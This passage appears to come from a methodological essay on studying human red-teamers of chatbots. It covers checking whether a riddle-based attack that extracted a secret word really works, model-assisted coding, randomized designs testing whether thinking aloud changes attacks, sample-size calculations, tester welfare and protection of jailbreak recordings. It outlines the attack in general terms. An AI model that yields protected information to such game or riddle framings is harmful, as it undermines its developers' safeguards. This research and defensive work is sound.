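As a first check, the researcher repeats the attempt perhaps 20 times, each time restoring the conversation as it stood after attempt 4 and sending the riddle request again. The original success shouldn't count towards the total, because the researcher chose that message for having worked. Attempts 3 and 4 need repeating as well, since the chatbot might have revealed a letter on another try.

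Larsen recommends one to ten samples per request, depending on how much randomness the model's settings allow. That is enough to learn what kind of response a request usually gets, but estimating a success rate takes more samples. If the riddle works in 10 of 20 repeats, the true rate could be between about 30% and 70%. If it fails all 20 times, the true rate could still be as high as 14%.

The next check is to change one element and leave the rest alone:

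- Send the riddle request as the opening message, which removes the earlier conversation.
- Ask for the riddle without any suggestion of playing, which removes the game.
- Keep the game but ask for the first letter in it, which brings back the kind of request the chatbot had refused.

If the riddle works just as well without any talk of playing, the red-teamer found a real weakness but was wrong about why the attack worked. Two people coding the transcript could never discover this from the transcript alone, however careful they were.

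These checks test a single message, but a strategy can guide many. To test the strategy, someone who doesn't know which attempts succeeded could write a dozen new games and a dozen new requests for facts, and the researcher could compare how often each set works. The judge's mistakes have to be similar for both sets. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems each fail on half of all attacks, and a judge scores about 80% of the replies from each correctly. But the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems, so their measured failure rates are 60% and 46%. A riddle is harder to score than a letter, which could create a similar false difference between strategies.

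### Can a model do the coding?

Two members of Wurgaft's team took an average of 8 hours and 15 minutes to code 50 attempts at the Game of 24 by hand, so coding all 4,947 usable attempts that way would have taken about 816 hours. A language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, coded them all in under two hours for $74.

The usable transcripts came from 541 people. For each transcript, the model wrote a short program that drew the player's search as a diagram. Each point showed the numbers still available, and each line showed a sum the player had considered. Software checked the diagram for impossible steps, such as using a number twice, and sent it back for correction up to five times.

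Wurgaft and colleagues compared the models' diagrams with those of the two human coders by counting the changes needed to turn one into the other. The diagrams from all seven models differed significantly more from the coders' diagrams than the coders' differed from each other. The models' diagrams mostly looked sensible, though, and the better models' scores overlapped considerably with the human scores.

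More worryingly, one finding depended on which model did the coding. The link between intermediate goals and success was weaker or disappeared when either of two other models did the coding instead of Claude. Those models made more errors, so Claude's coding may well be right, but a researcher using only one model would not have seen the discrepancy.

Newer models should do better than those from 2025, and the expert in Liu's study already rated models' labels about as highly as people's. Labeling red-teamers' strategies would still be harder to automate than labeling strategies in the Game of 24, because software can check whether 3 × 8 makes 24 but not whether somebody was testing a filter. Even for the arithmetic game, the diagrams couldn't represent a hunch like "There has to be some multiplication here", the kind of remark that researchers studying red-teamers would want to keep.

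A researcher who has logs but no recordings might ask a model to supply the missing thoughts. *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (Borchers, Vie and Azevedo, 2026) tested something close to this with 630 remarks from the chemistry recordings. GPT-4.1 was given what a student had just said and asked to continue as a novice thinking aloud. Its remarks were longer than the real ones and followed much more smoothly from what came before. Where one student said only "Two atoms", the model generated a step-by-step reconstruction of the whole problem. Giving the model more context made its remarks slightly more like the student's but even more unnaturally coherent.

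GPT-4.1 also overestimated the students. They got about 36% of the steps right, but it put their average chance of getting a step right at 69%, and at 83% when it had more information.

The study used simple prompts, one school subject and a model that is now several generations old, so a newer model with good examples might produce a more convincing imitation, but it would still have to invent the reasons. Given the log of the six attempts, a model could easily write a sensible plan that leads from the letter count to the riddle. But the red-teamer might have tried the riddle after giving up on letters in irritation, and the log fits both accounts.

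### What a map is good for

A map of strategies can show which approaches nobody has tried. If it showed a gap like the one in the Game of 24, where many players never considered division, the organiser would know what to have the next group try. The reasons people gave for rejecting an idea also matter, because an idea that five people dismissed as too silly may be more worth trying than one that five people thought through and rejected.

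Maps can also help train testers. A newcomer who rewords the same request twenty times could see how many refusals experienced testers accept before changing approach, and hear what they noticed in the reply that prompted the change. The map should include the experienced testers' failed sessions, or the newcomer will learn to copy lucky runs.

For automated tests, each label can become a family of messages, and the arrows can become rules about what to try after a refusal. A developer who learned about the riddle could generate hundreds of requests for riddles, rhymes and crossword clues and rerun them after every update. These requests would test for the weakness even if the chatbot had never relaxed.

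## How could a study tell whether narration changed the attacks?

Researchers could assign red-teamers at random to narrate or to stay silent, give everyone the same task, and compare the attacks in the logs. Without random assignment, the narrators might be people who like talking, and they may attack differently anyway. Double and Birney call running an experiment both with and without the self-reports best practice. The main obstacle is sample size, since detecting even a moderate effect on success takes hundreds of people in each group.

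### Three groups, or four

The first group attacks in silence and knows that nobody will ask about the session later. The second thinks aloud while attacking. The third attacks in silence, then watches a replay of the session and describes what they remember thinking.

Comparing the two silent groups shows whether expecting to give an account changes the work. Usability experiments like the one by van den Haak and colleagues can't show this, because their only silent users were the ones who reported afterwards. Russo and colleagues found signs that expecting to talk can alter how people do a task, although Hertzum reasons that talking afterwards can't.

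The researchers therefore have to tell the third group about the replay in advance. If the replay were a surprise, it couldn't affect the attacks, and the researchers could merge the two silent groups for a more precise comparison, but they wouldn't learn whether expecting a replay changes the attacks. The replay is also hard to keep secret when red-teamers share a group chat.

A fourth group would explain each message before sending it, to separate the effect of explaining from that of talking. Hertzum noticed that success rates tended to differ less between people who talked during a task and people who talked after it in studies of classic thinking aloud than in studies of relaxed thinking aloud. But those studies tested different products on different people, so explaining may not account for the pattern. Randomly assigning people to groups within one study would remove that doubt. If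 the explainers' attacks differ from the silent group's and the ordinary narrators' don't, explaining is the likely cause.

### What has to stay the same

Every group needs to attack the same version of the model. Kim and colleagues let participants choose a chatbot they knew, so the attacks were spread across ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Perplexity. That suited a study of lived experience, but it would add a lot of noise to a comparison of methods. A company can also update a hosted model during a study, so a frozen copy is safer. If the researchers can't get one, they should at least run all the groups during the same weeks.

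The interface also matters, according to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*. Some of OpenAI's testing tools show several replies to the same prompt side by side, so one attempt gives the red-teamer several chances to succeed.

The study should use several harmless stand-in goals, such as the secret word, because narration might help red-teamers exploit one kind of weakness and hinder them with another. Researchers can use a pilot to find goals that about half of silent red-teamers achieve in the time allowed. If nearly everybody succeeds or nearly everybody fails, the groups' success rates can't differ much.

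Pay and any bonus for success should be the same for everyone, with the replay group paid extra only for its extra time. The researcher should stay out of the room in every session and let software give any reminders. Hertzum's review suggests that people who work in silence and talk afterwards find an evaluator's presence more disturbing than people who talk as they work do, so a researcher's presence would affect the groups differently. Double and Birney describe the "John Henry effect", in which people change their behaviour because they know they are in the comparison group, so the researcher should not call the silent group the control in front of participants.

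The judges who score the attacks should see the goal, the messages and the replies, but not the red-teamer's group or the time stamps, which might reveal the group. They also need a rule for attacks that succeed by luck. In its *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2024, revised March 2025), Japan's AI Safety Institute advises testers to set clear criteria for success and a matching number of repeat runs. The researchers could then report both whether an attack worked when the red-teamer sent it and how often it worked when repeated.

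### What to measure

The simplest outcome to measure is whether a red-teamer succeeded at least once in the session. That depends on both how fast she works and how good her messages are, so the study also needs the number of attempts and the success rate per attempt. The same number of successes can reflect very different success rates. The Technology Coalition's *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* (2026) gives the example of 500 harmful outputs from 1,000 attempts and 500 from 10 million.

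If sessions end at the first success, the best red-teamers will make the fewest attempts. Counting attempts per minute up to the first success avoids mistaking them for slow workers.

Time to first success is easy to mismeasure because some people never succeed during the session. Suppose five silent red-teamers succeed after 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 minutes, an average of 30. If narration delays each of them by 12 minutes and the session lasts an hour, four succeed, after 22, 32, 42 and 52 minutes, and the fifth runs out of time. The average for those who succeeded is 37 minutes, so the delay looks like 7 minutes instead of 12. Survival analysis handles this by counting the fifth person as "not yet successful at 60 minutes". Medical researchers use the same method for patients who are still alive when a trial ends.

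The variety of strategies also depends on speed, since somebody who makes 40 attempts has more chances to try something new than somebody who makes 32. Comparing only each person's first 20 attempts would be fairer. The researchers should also count how many different weaknesses each group found in total, because ten people who each try four strategies might all try the same four.

Both groups could use a similar mix of strategies and still not search equally well. *Using think-aloud methods to investigate inter- and intra-individual differences in reading processes* (van den Broek, 2026) reviewed studies of schoolchildren and found that struggling readers used much the same range of mental processes as good readers, but more of their inferences were wrong. A red-teamer can likewise choose a sensible strategy and carry it out badly.

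The study could measure persistence, the number of further attempts a person makes with the same strategy after a refusal, to test whether saying a theory aloud commits people to it. The researchers should also record who stops early, as one of Kim's participants did ten minutes before the end. Narration may make people give up, and leaving those people out of the analysis would hide that effect.

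If the six outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one shows a "significant" difference by luck is about 26% (1 − 0.95⁶). The researchers should therefore name one main outcome before they start. Success per session suits someone who cares about results, but someone studying how people discover attacks might choose variety or persistence.

Even a well-chosen average can hide opposite effects in different people. The researchers can check for this by recording experience and self-confidence beforehand, but asking about confidence can itself affect performance. Double and Birney describe an experiment in which people rated how confident they were that two squares were the same colour. These ratings affected reasoning performance even though they were irrelevant to it, but not when the question left out the word "confident". The researchers should therefore ask about confidence in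 a sign-up form days before the session.

### Coding without the sound

Silent sessions produce only logs, so the narrated sessions also need to be coded from their logs alone. Otherwise the groups will seem to differ even if they attacked in the same way.

In the secret-word session, for example, the red-teamer announced a game and then asked whether the last letter was N. A coder with the recording had evidence of two strategies, but a coder with only the log would have seen another question about a fact. If she had done the same thing in silence, her session would have looked less varied. MeasuringU's evaluators probably found more problems in narrated videos partly because they, too, could hear the narration.

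Coders can use any record that exists for every group, including deleted text and screen video without sound. The comparison also excludes the replay group's later accounts. AISI recommends putting a proxy, a relay that records everything passing through it, between the tester and the model. This provides the same kind of record of what each group sent.

Researchers need two sets of labels to separate what narration reveals about the attacks from how it changes them. Once they have finalized the labels made from the logs alone, different coders can label the narrated sessions again with the sound on. The difference between the two sets of labels for the narrated sessions shows how much narration reveals. The difference between the log-only labels for the narrated and silent groups shows how much narration changes the attacks.

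### How many people?

Suppose half of silent red-teamers succeed and the researchers want to be able to detect a fall to 40% among narrators. The usual standards are 80% power, meaning that a study would detect a real difference of that size four times out of five, and a 5% significance level, meaning that it would report a difference one time in twenty if there were none. With one session per person, the number needed in each group is

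n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates and p̄ is their average. Here they are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.45. The first term in the brackets is 1.379 and the second is 0.589, which gives about 388 people per group.

To show that narration is harmless, the researchers need an equivalence test. They choose a margin in advance, say 10 points, and check whether the data rule out both a fall and a rise larger than that. If the true success rate is 50% in both groups, the number per group is

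n = 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × (1.645 + 1.282)² / 0.1²

or about 429. Both numbers climb steeply as the difference gets smaller:

| Size of difference or margin | People per group to detect a fall from 50% | People per group to show equivalence around 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 93 | 108 |
| 10 points | 388 | 429 |
| 5 points | 1,565 | 1,713 |

Three groups of 388 make 1,164 people, and four make 1,552. If the researchers compare two groups with the silent one and use a stricter significance level to account for the two comparisons, they need about 470 people per group.

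The simplest effect would be that narration slows people down, so they make fewer attempts. Even 388 people may be too few to detect this from success rates. If each attempt has a 3% chance of success, making a fifth fewer attempts lowers the share of people who succeed from about 70% to 62%, and detecting that drop takes about 550 people per group. Measuring attempts per minute would detect the slowdown with far fewer people, because every session gives a speed, not just a success or failure. The researchers can't solve the problem by treating 388 people with 30 attempts each as 11,640 independent observations, because one person's attempts resemble one another and each depends on the last.

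With 50 people per group, a study could reliably detect an effect only if the success rate fell from 50% to about 23% or lower. Smaller studies can produce large differences by chance. Only one of the 16 comparisons of task success in Hertzum's review found a significant difference. In that comparison, users who talked during the tasks succeeded 42% of the time, against 100% for users who worked in silence and then talked over a screen recording. But another group in the same study, who also worked in silence and then talked over a record of their gaze, succeeded only 60% of the time. Much of the 40-point gap between the two silent groups was probably due to chance, since they differed only in what they did after the tasks.

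### More than one session each

Few skilled red-teamers are available, so researchers will be tempted to use each one several times. In the simplest design, each person does one silent session and one narrated session, and the researchers compare the two. If a person's results in the two sessions correlate at 0.3, the study would need about 275 people to detect the fall from 50% to 40%, compared with 776 split between two separate groups. The 0.3 is a guess that a pilot would have to check.

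When the same person does both a narrated and a silent session, what they learn in one can affect the other. One of Kim's participants used role-play in five of eight attacks, casting the model as an interviewer, a member of an online community and a person on a blind date, among others. If she had discovered role-play while narrating, she would have used it in her silent session too, and the log of that session would partly reflect the effects of narration.

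Randomly choosing half the participants to narrate first balances the effects of practice, but it doesn't remove an effect that carries over in only one direction. Someone who has just narrated for an hour may keep organising her thoughts the same way when she works silently, while an hour of silence probably has no such effect on later narration. Using goals that depend on different weaknesses in the two sessions would help, as would a break of a few days between them.

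The researchers can also compare the first sessions alone, because nothing can have carried over from an earlier session. But with about 137 people starting in each condition, that comparison would detect only differences of roughly 17 points or more.

Keeping each person in the same group for several sessions is safer. Four sessions each would reduce the number of people needed per group from 388 to about 185, again assuming a correlation of 0.3. People would still learn, but what they learned while narrating would stay in the narrating group. The researchers could also see whether any effect faded as people got used to talking.

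### Instructions and practice

All groups can start with the same two sentences: "Attack the chatbot as you would if you were alone. Any idea is fine to try, however rough." The second sentence gives the silent groups the same encouragement to try stray ideas that narrators may take from their own instruction. The rest of the instruction differs:

| Group | What the researcher adds |
|---|---|
| Silent | "You don't need to say anything, and we won't ask you about it afterwards." |
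| Thinking aloud | "Say aloud whatever passes through your mind. Don't explain it or tidy it up." |
| Replay | "You don't need to say anything. Afterwards, we'll watch the recording and you can tell us what you remember thinking." |
| Explaining | "Before you send each message, say aloud why you chose it." |

These instructions adapt the classic procedure and avoid the word "strategy", which could lead people to plan. Software can remind the thinking-aloud group to "keep talking" after 30 seconds of silence, but it should wait while the model is generating a reply, because a reminder then could push people to justify their last message. During the replay, the researcher can ask "What were you thinking here?" and should accept "I don't remember" as an answer.

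Moderators will need training too. In *Practices and Challenges of Using Think-Aloud Protocols in Industry*, an international survey, most usability professionals said they probed participants, asked for particular kinds of content and skipped the practice session. A moderator with those habits could turn the thinking-aloud group into a second explaining group.

Researchers disagree about whether think-aloud practice should resemble the real task. *Investigating the Comparative Suitability of Traditional and Task-Specific Think Aloud Training* (2020) randomly assigned 20 competitive golfers to Ericsson and Simon's standard training or to training with golf examples. The two groups did not differ significantly in how much they said or what kinds of things they said, but those given golf examples found the training clearer. With ten golfers in each group, the study could have missed quite large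 differences. All the golfers thought aloud, so the study also can't show whether either kind of training changed how they played.

A red-teaming study could repeat the comparison by giving half the narrators mental arithmetic to practise on and the other half a chat about planning a picnic. The chat is closer to the real task but, unlike a practice attack, doesn't teach participants how to break the model. The silent groups should do the same exercises without narrating, so that everyone starts with the same amount of practice. The study should compare the attacks as well as what the narrators say.

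Some people asked to narrate will hardly speak. Van Someren and colleagues advise stopping with such people, which makes sense if the aim is a useful recording. In this study, dropping them would bias the comparison, because the silent group would still include people who would have hardly spoken if asked to narrate. The researchers should analyse all participants in the groups they were assigned to, however little they say. The result is then the effect of asking people to narrate, which is what an organiser deciding whether to ask needs to know. Van den Broek also warns that verbal skill affects how well people can express their thoughts, so a quiet narrator may have had as many ideas as a fluent one.

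### Consent and welfare

Before they agree to take part, red-teamers need to know what content they may see, that the study records their screen and possibly their voice, who will listen, and how long the recordings will last. Kim and colleagues explained the consent form aloud at the start and continued only with people who confirmed that they agreed. Participants could pause or stop at any time and still receive full pay.

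Attacking a machine can hurt the person doing it. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) describes a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which people gave electric shocks to a computer-generated learner. They showed physical signs of stress even though they knew she wasn't real, and some stress remained when she communicated only by text. Pendse and colleagues argue that red-teamers face a similar strain because they act out harmful roles as well as seeing harmful content. Red-teamers who narrate would also have to speak those roles aloud.

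Harmless goals avoid much of this. For studies that need offensive material, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) describes precautions Anthropic took with its testers. Anthropic gave them specific warnings, told them to attempt only what was within their personal risk tolerance, and encouraged them to take breaks and limit their exposure. Personal limits could distort the comparison, though, if narrators avoided more topics than silent red-teamers. Researchers can reduce this problem by asking people, before assigning them to groups, which topics they would refuse, while leaving everyone free to refuse more later.

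Kim's distress measurements are a reason to monitor all the groups for distress, and especially to check whether narration makes the work more frustrating. Among the 20 participants, those who found the task more frustrating also tended to report a larger rise in negative emotions (a correlation of 0.54). Researchers trained in counselling psychology watched for distress and were ready to end the session, and participants had contact details for free counselling for a week afterwards.

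*AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) warns that tracking red-teamers' wellbeing can get entangled with workplace surveillance. If the participants are employees, their employer shouldn't have access to the think-aloud recordings, which might include someone saying that she is bored, upset or sick of her manager. The same article suggests that support from people who do similar work may be one of the most effective protections. Banning participants from discussing their sessions would remove that support, so a study could instead ask them to keep their methods to themselves until it ends but leave them free to talk about how they feel.

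### Recordings that contain working attacks

The record of a successful session shows how to break a model. OpenAI's paper on external red-teaming classes little-known jailbreaks as information hazards and calls for controlling information, strict access rules and responsible disclosure. AISI says testers should protect their records and keep them for a specified period, following the organisation's rules for confidential information.

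Narration makes the study's data harder to protect. A transcript can still reveal an attack after the typed messages are deleted, for example if the red-teamer says "it works if you ask in French". Her voice also identifies her in the audio, so replacing her name with a number is not enough to make her anonymous. It would be sensible to keep audio, logs and names in separate encrypted stores, limit access to specified people, and delete the audio once somebody has checked the transcript and the coding.

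Transcription should run on the research team's own machines where possible, because an outside transcription company would also receive the attacks. For outside contractors in general, AISI recommends an agreement that covers confidential information and security measures, forbids subcontracting and allows audits where necessary. It also tells testers to have their temporary accounts suspended or deleted when the attacks are over.

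If participants find a serious weakness, the researchers can't wait until the study ends to report it. AISI advises agreeing in advance whom to tell and sharing urgent findings at once. The developer may then fix the model, and later participants would be attacking a different one. This is another reason to run the study on a private, frozen copy, which stays the same while the developer fixes the public model.

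Some material creates legal duties. The Technology Coalition, an industry group that works against online child sexual abuse, notes that the law limits what testers may generate or possess, and that a test can produce illegal content unintentionally. It recommends using lawful substitutes where testers can't test directly, and setting up reporting procedures before testing begins. A study with a secret word as its goal is very unlikely to need these measures, but red-teamers can type anything and could stray from the task.

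Before the first session, the researchers also have to settle what they can publish. According to OpenAI's *Red Teaming Network*, members' projects are often subject to nondisclosure agreements or stay confidential indefinitely. Under such terms, a team could spend a year on a comparison and be unable to report it. Counts, timings and broad strategy labels are usually enough to show whether the groups differed, and they reveal much less than the transcripts.

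### A version for a small team

A team of eight can run a small study by narrating some of its ordinary sessions, leaving the others silent and comparing the logs. Each person might do eight sessions, four narrated and four silent. The order has to be random because people would otherwise tend to narrate when they felt fresh or had a promising idea. Every session needs a new goal, and someone outside the team should judge the results without knowing which sessions were narrated.

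This gives 32 narrated sessions and 32 silent ones. Even if all the sessions were independent, the team could reliably detect a change in success rate only if it were about 35 percentage points or more. A change in speed would be easier to detect. If the number of attempts the same person makes per session has a standard deviation of about 10, the team would have nearly a 90% chance of detecting a drop from 40 attempts to 32.

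The result might not apply to anyone beyond those eight people, but that may be enough for a team deciding whether to record its own work. If narrators send a third fewer messages or stop trying odd ideas, the team can keep most sessions silent and narrate only a few. If the logs from narrated and silent sessions look alike, it can narrate more often, but it should keep scheduling some silent sessions because people's habits and the models they attack will change.
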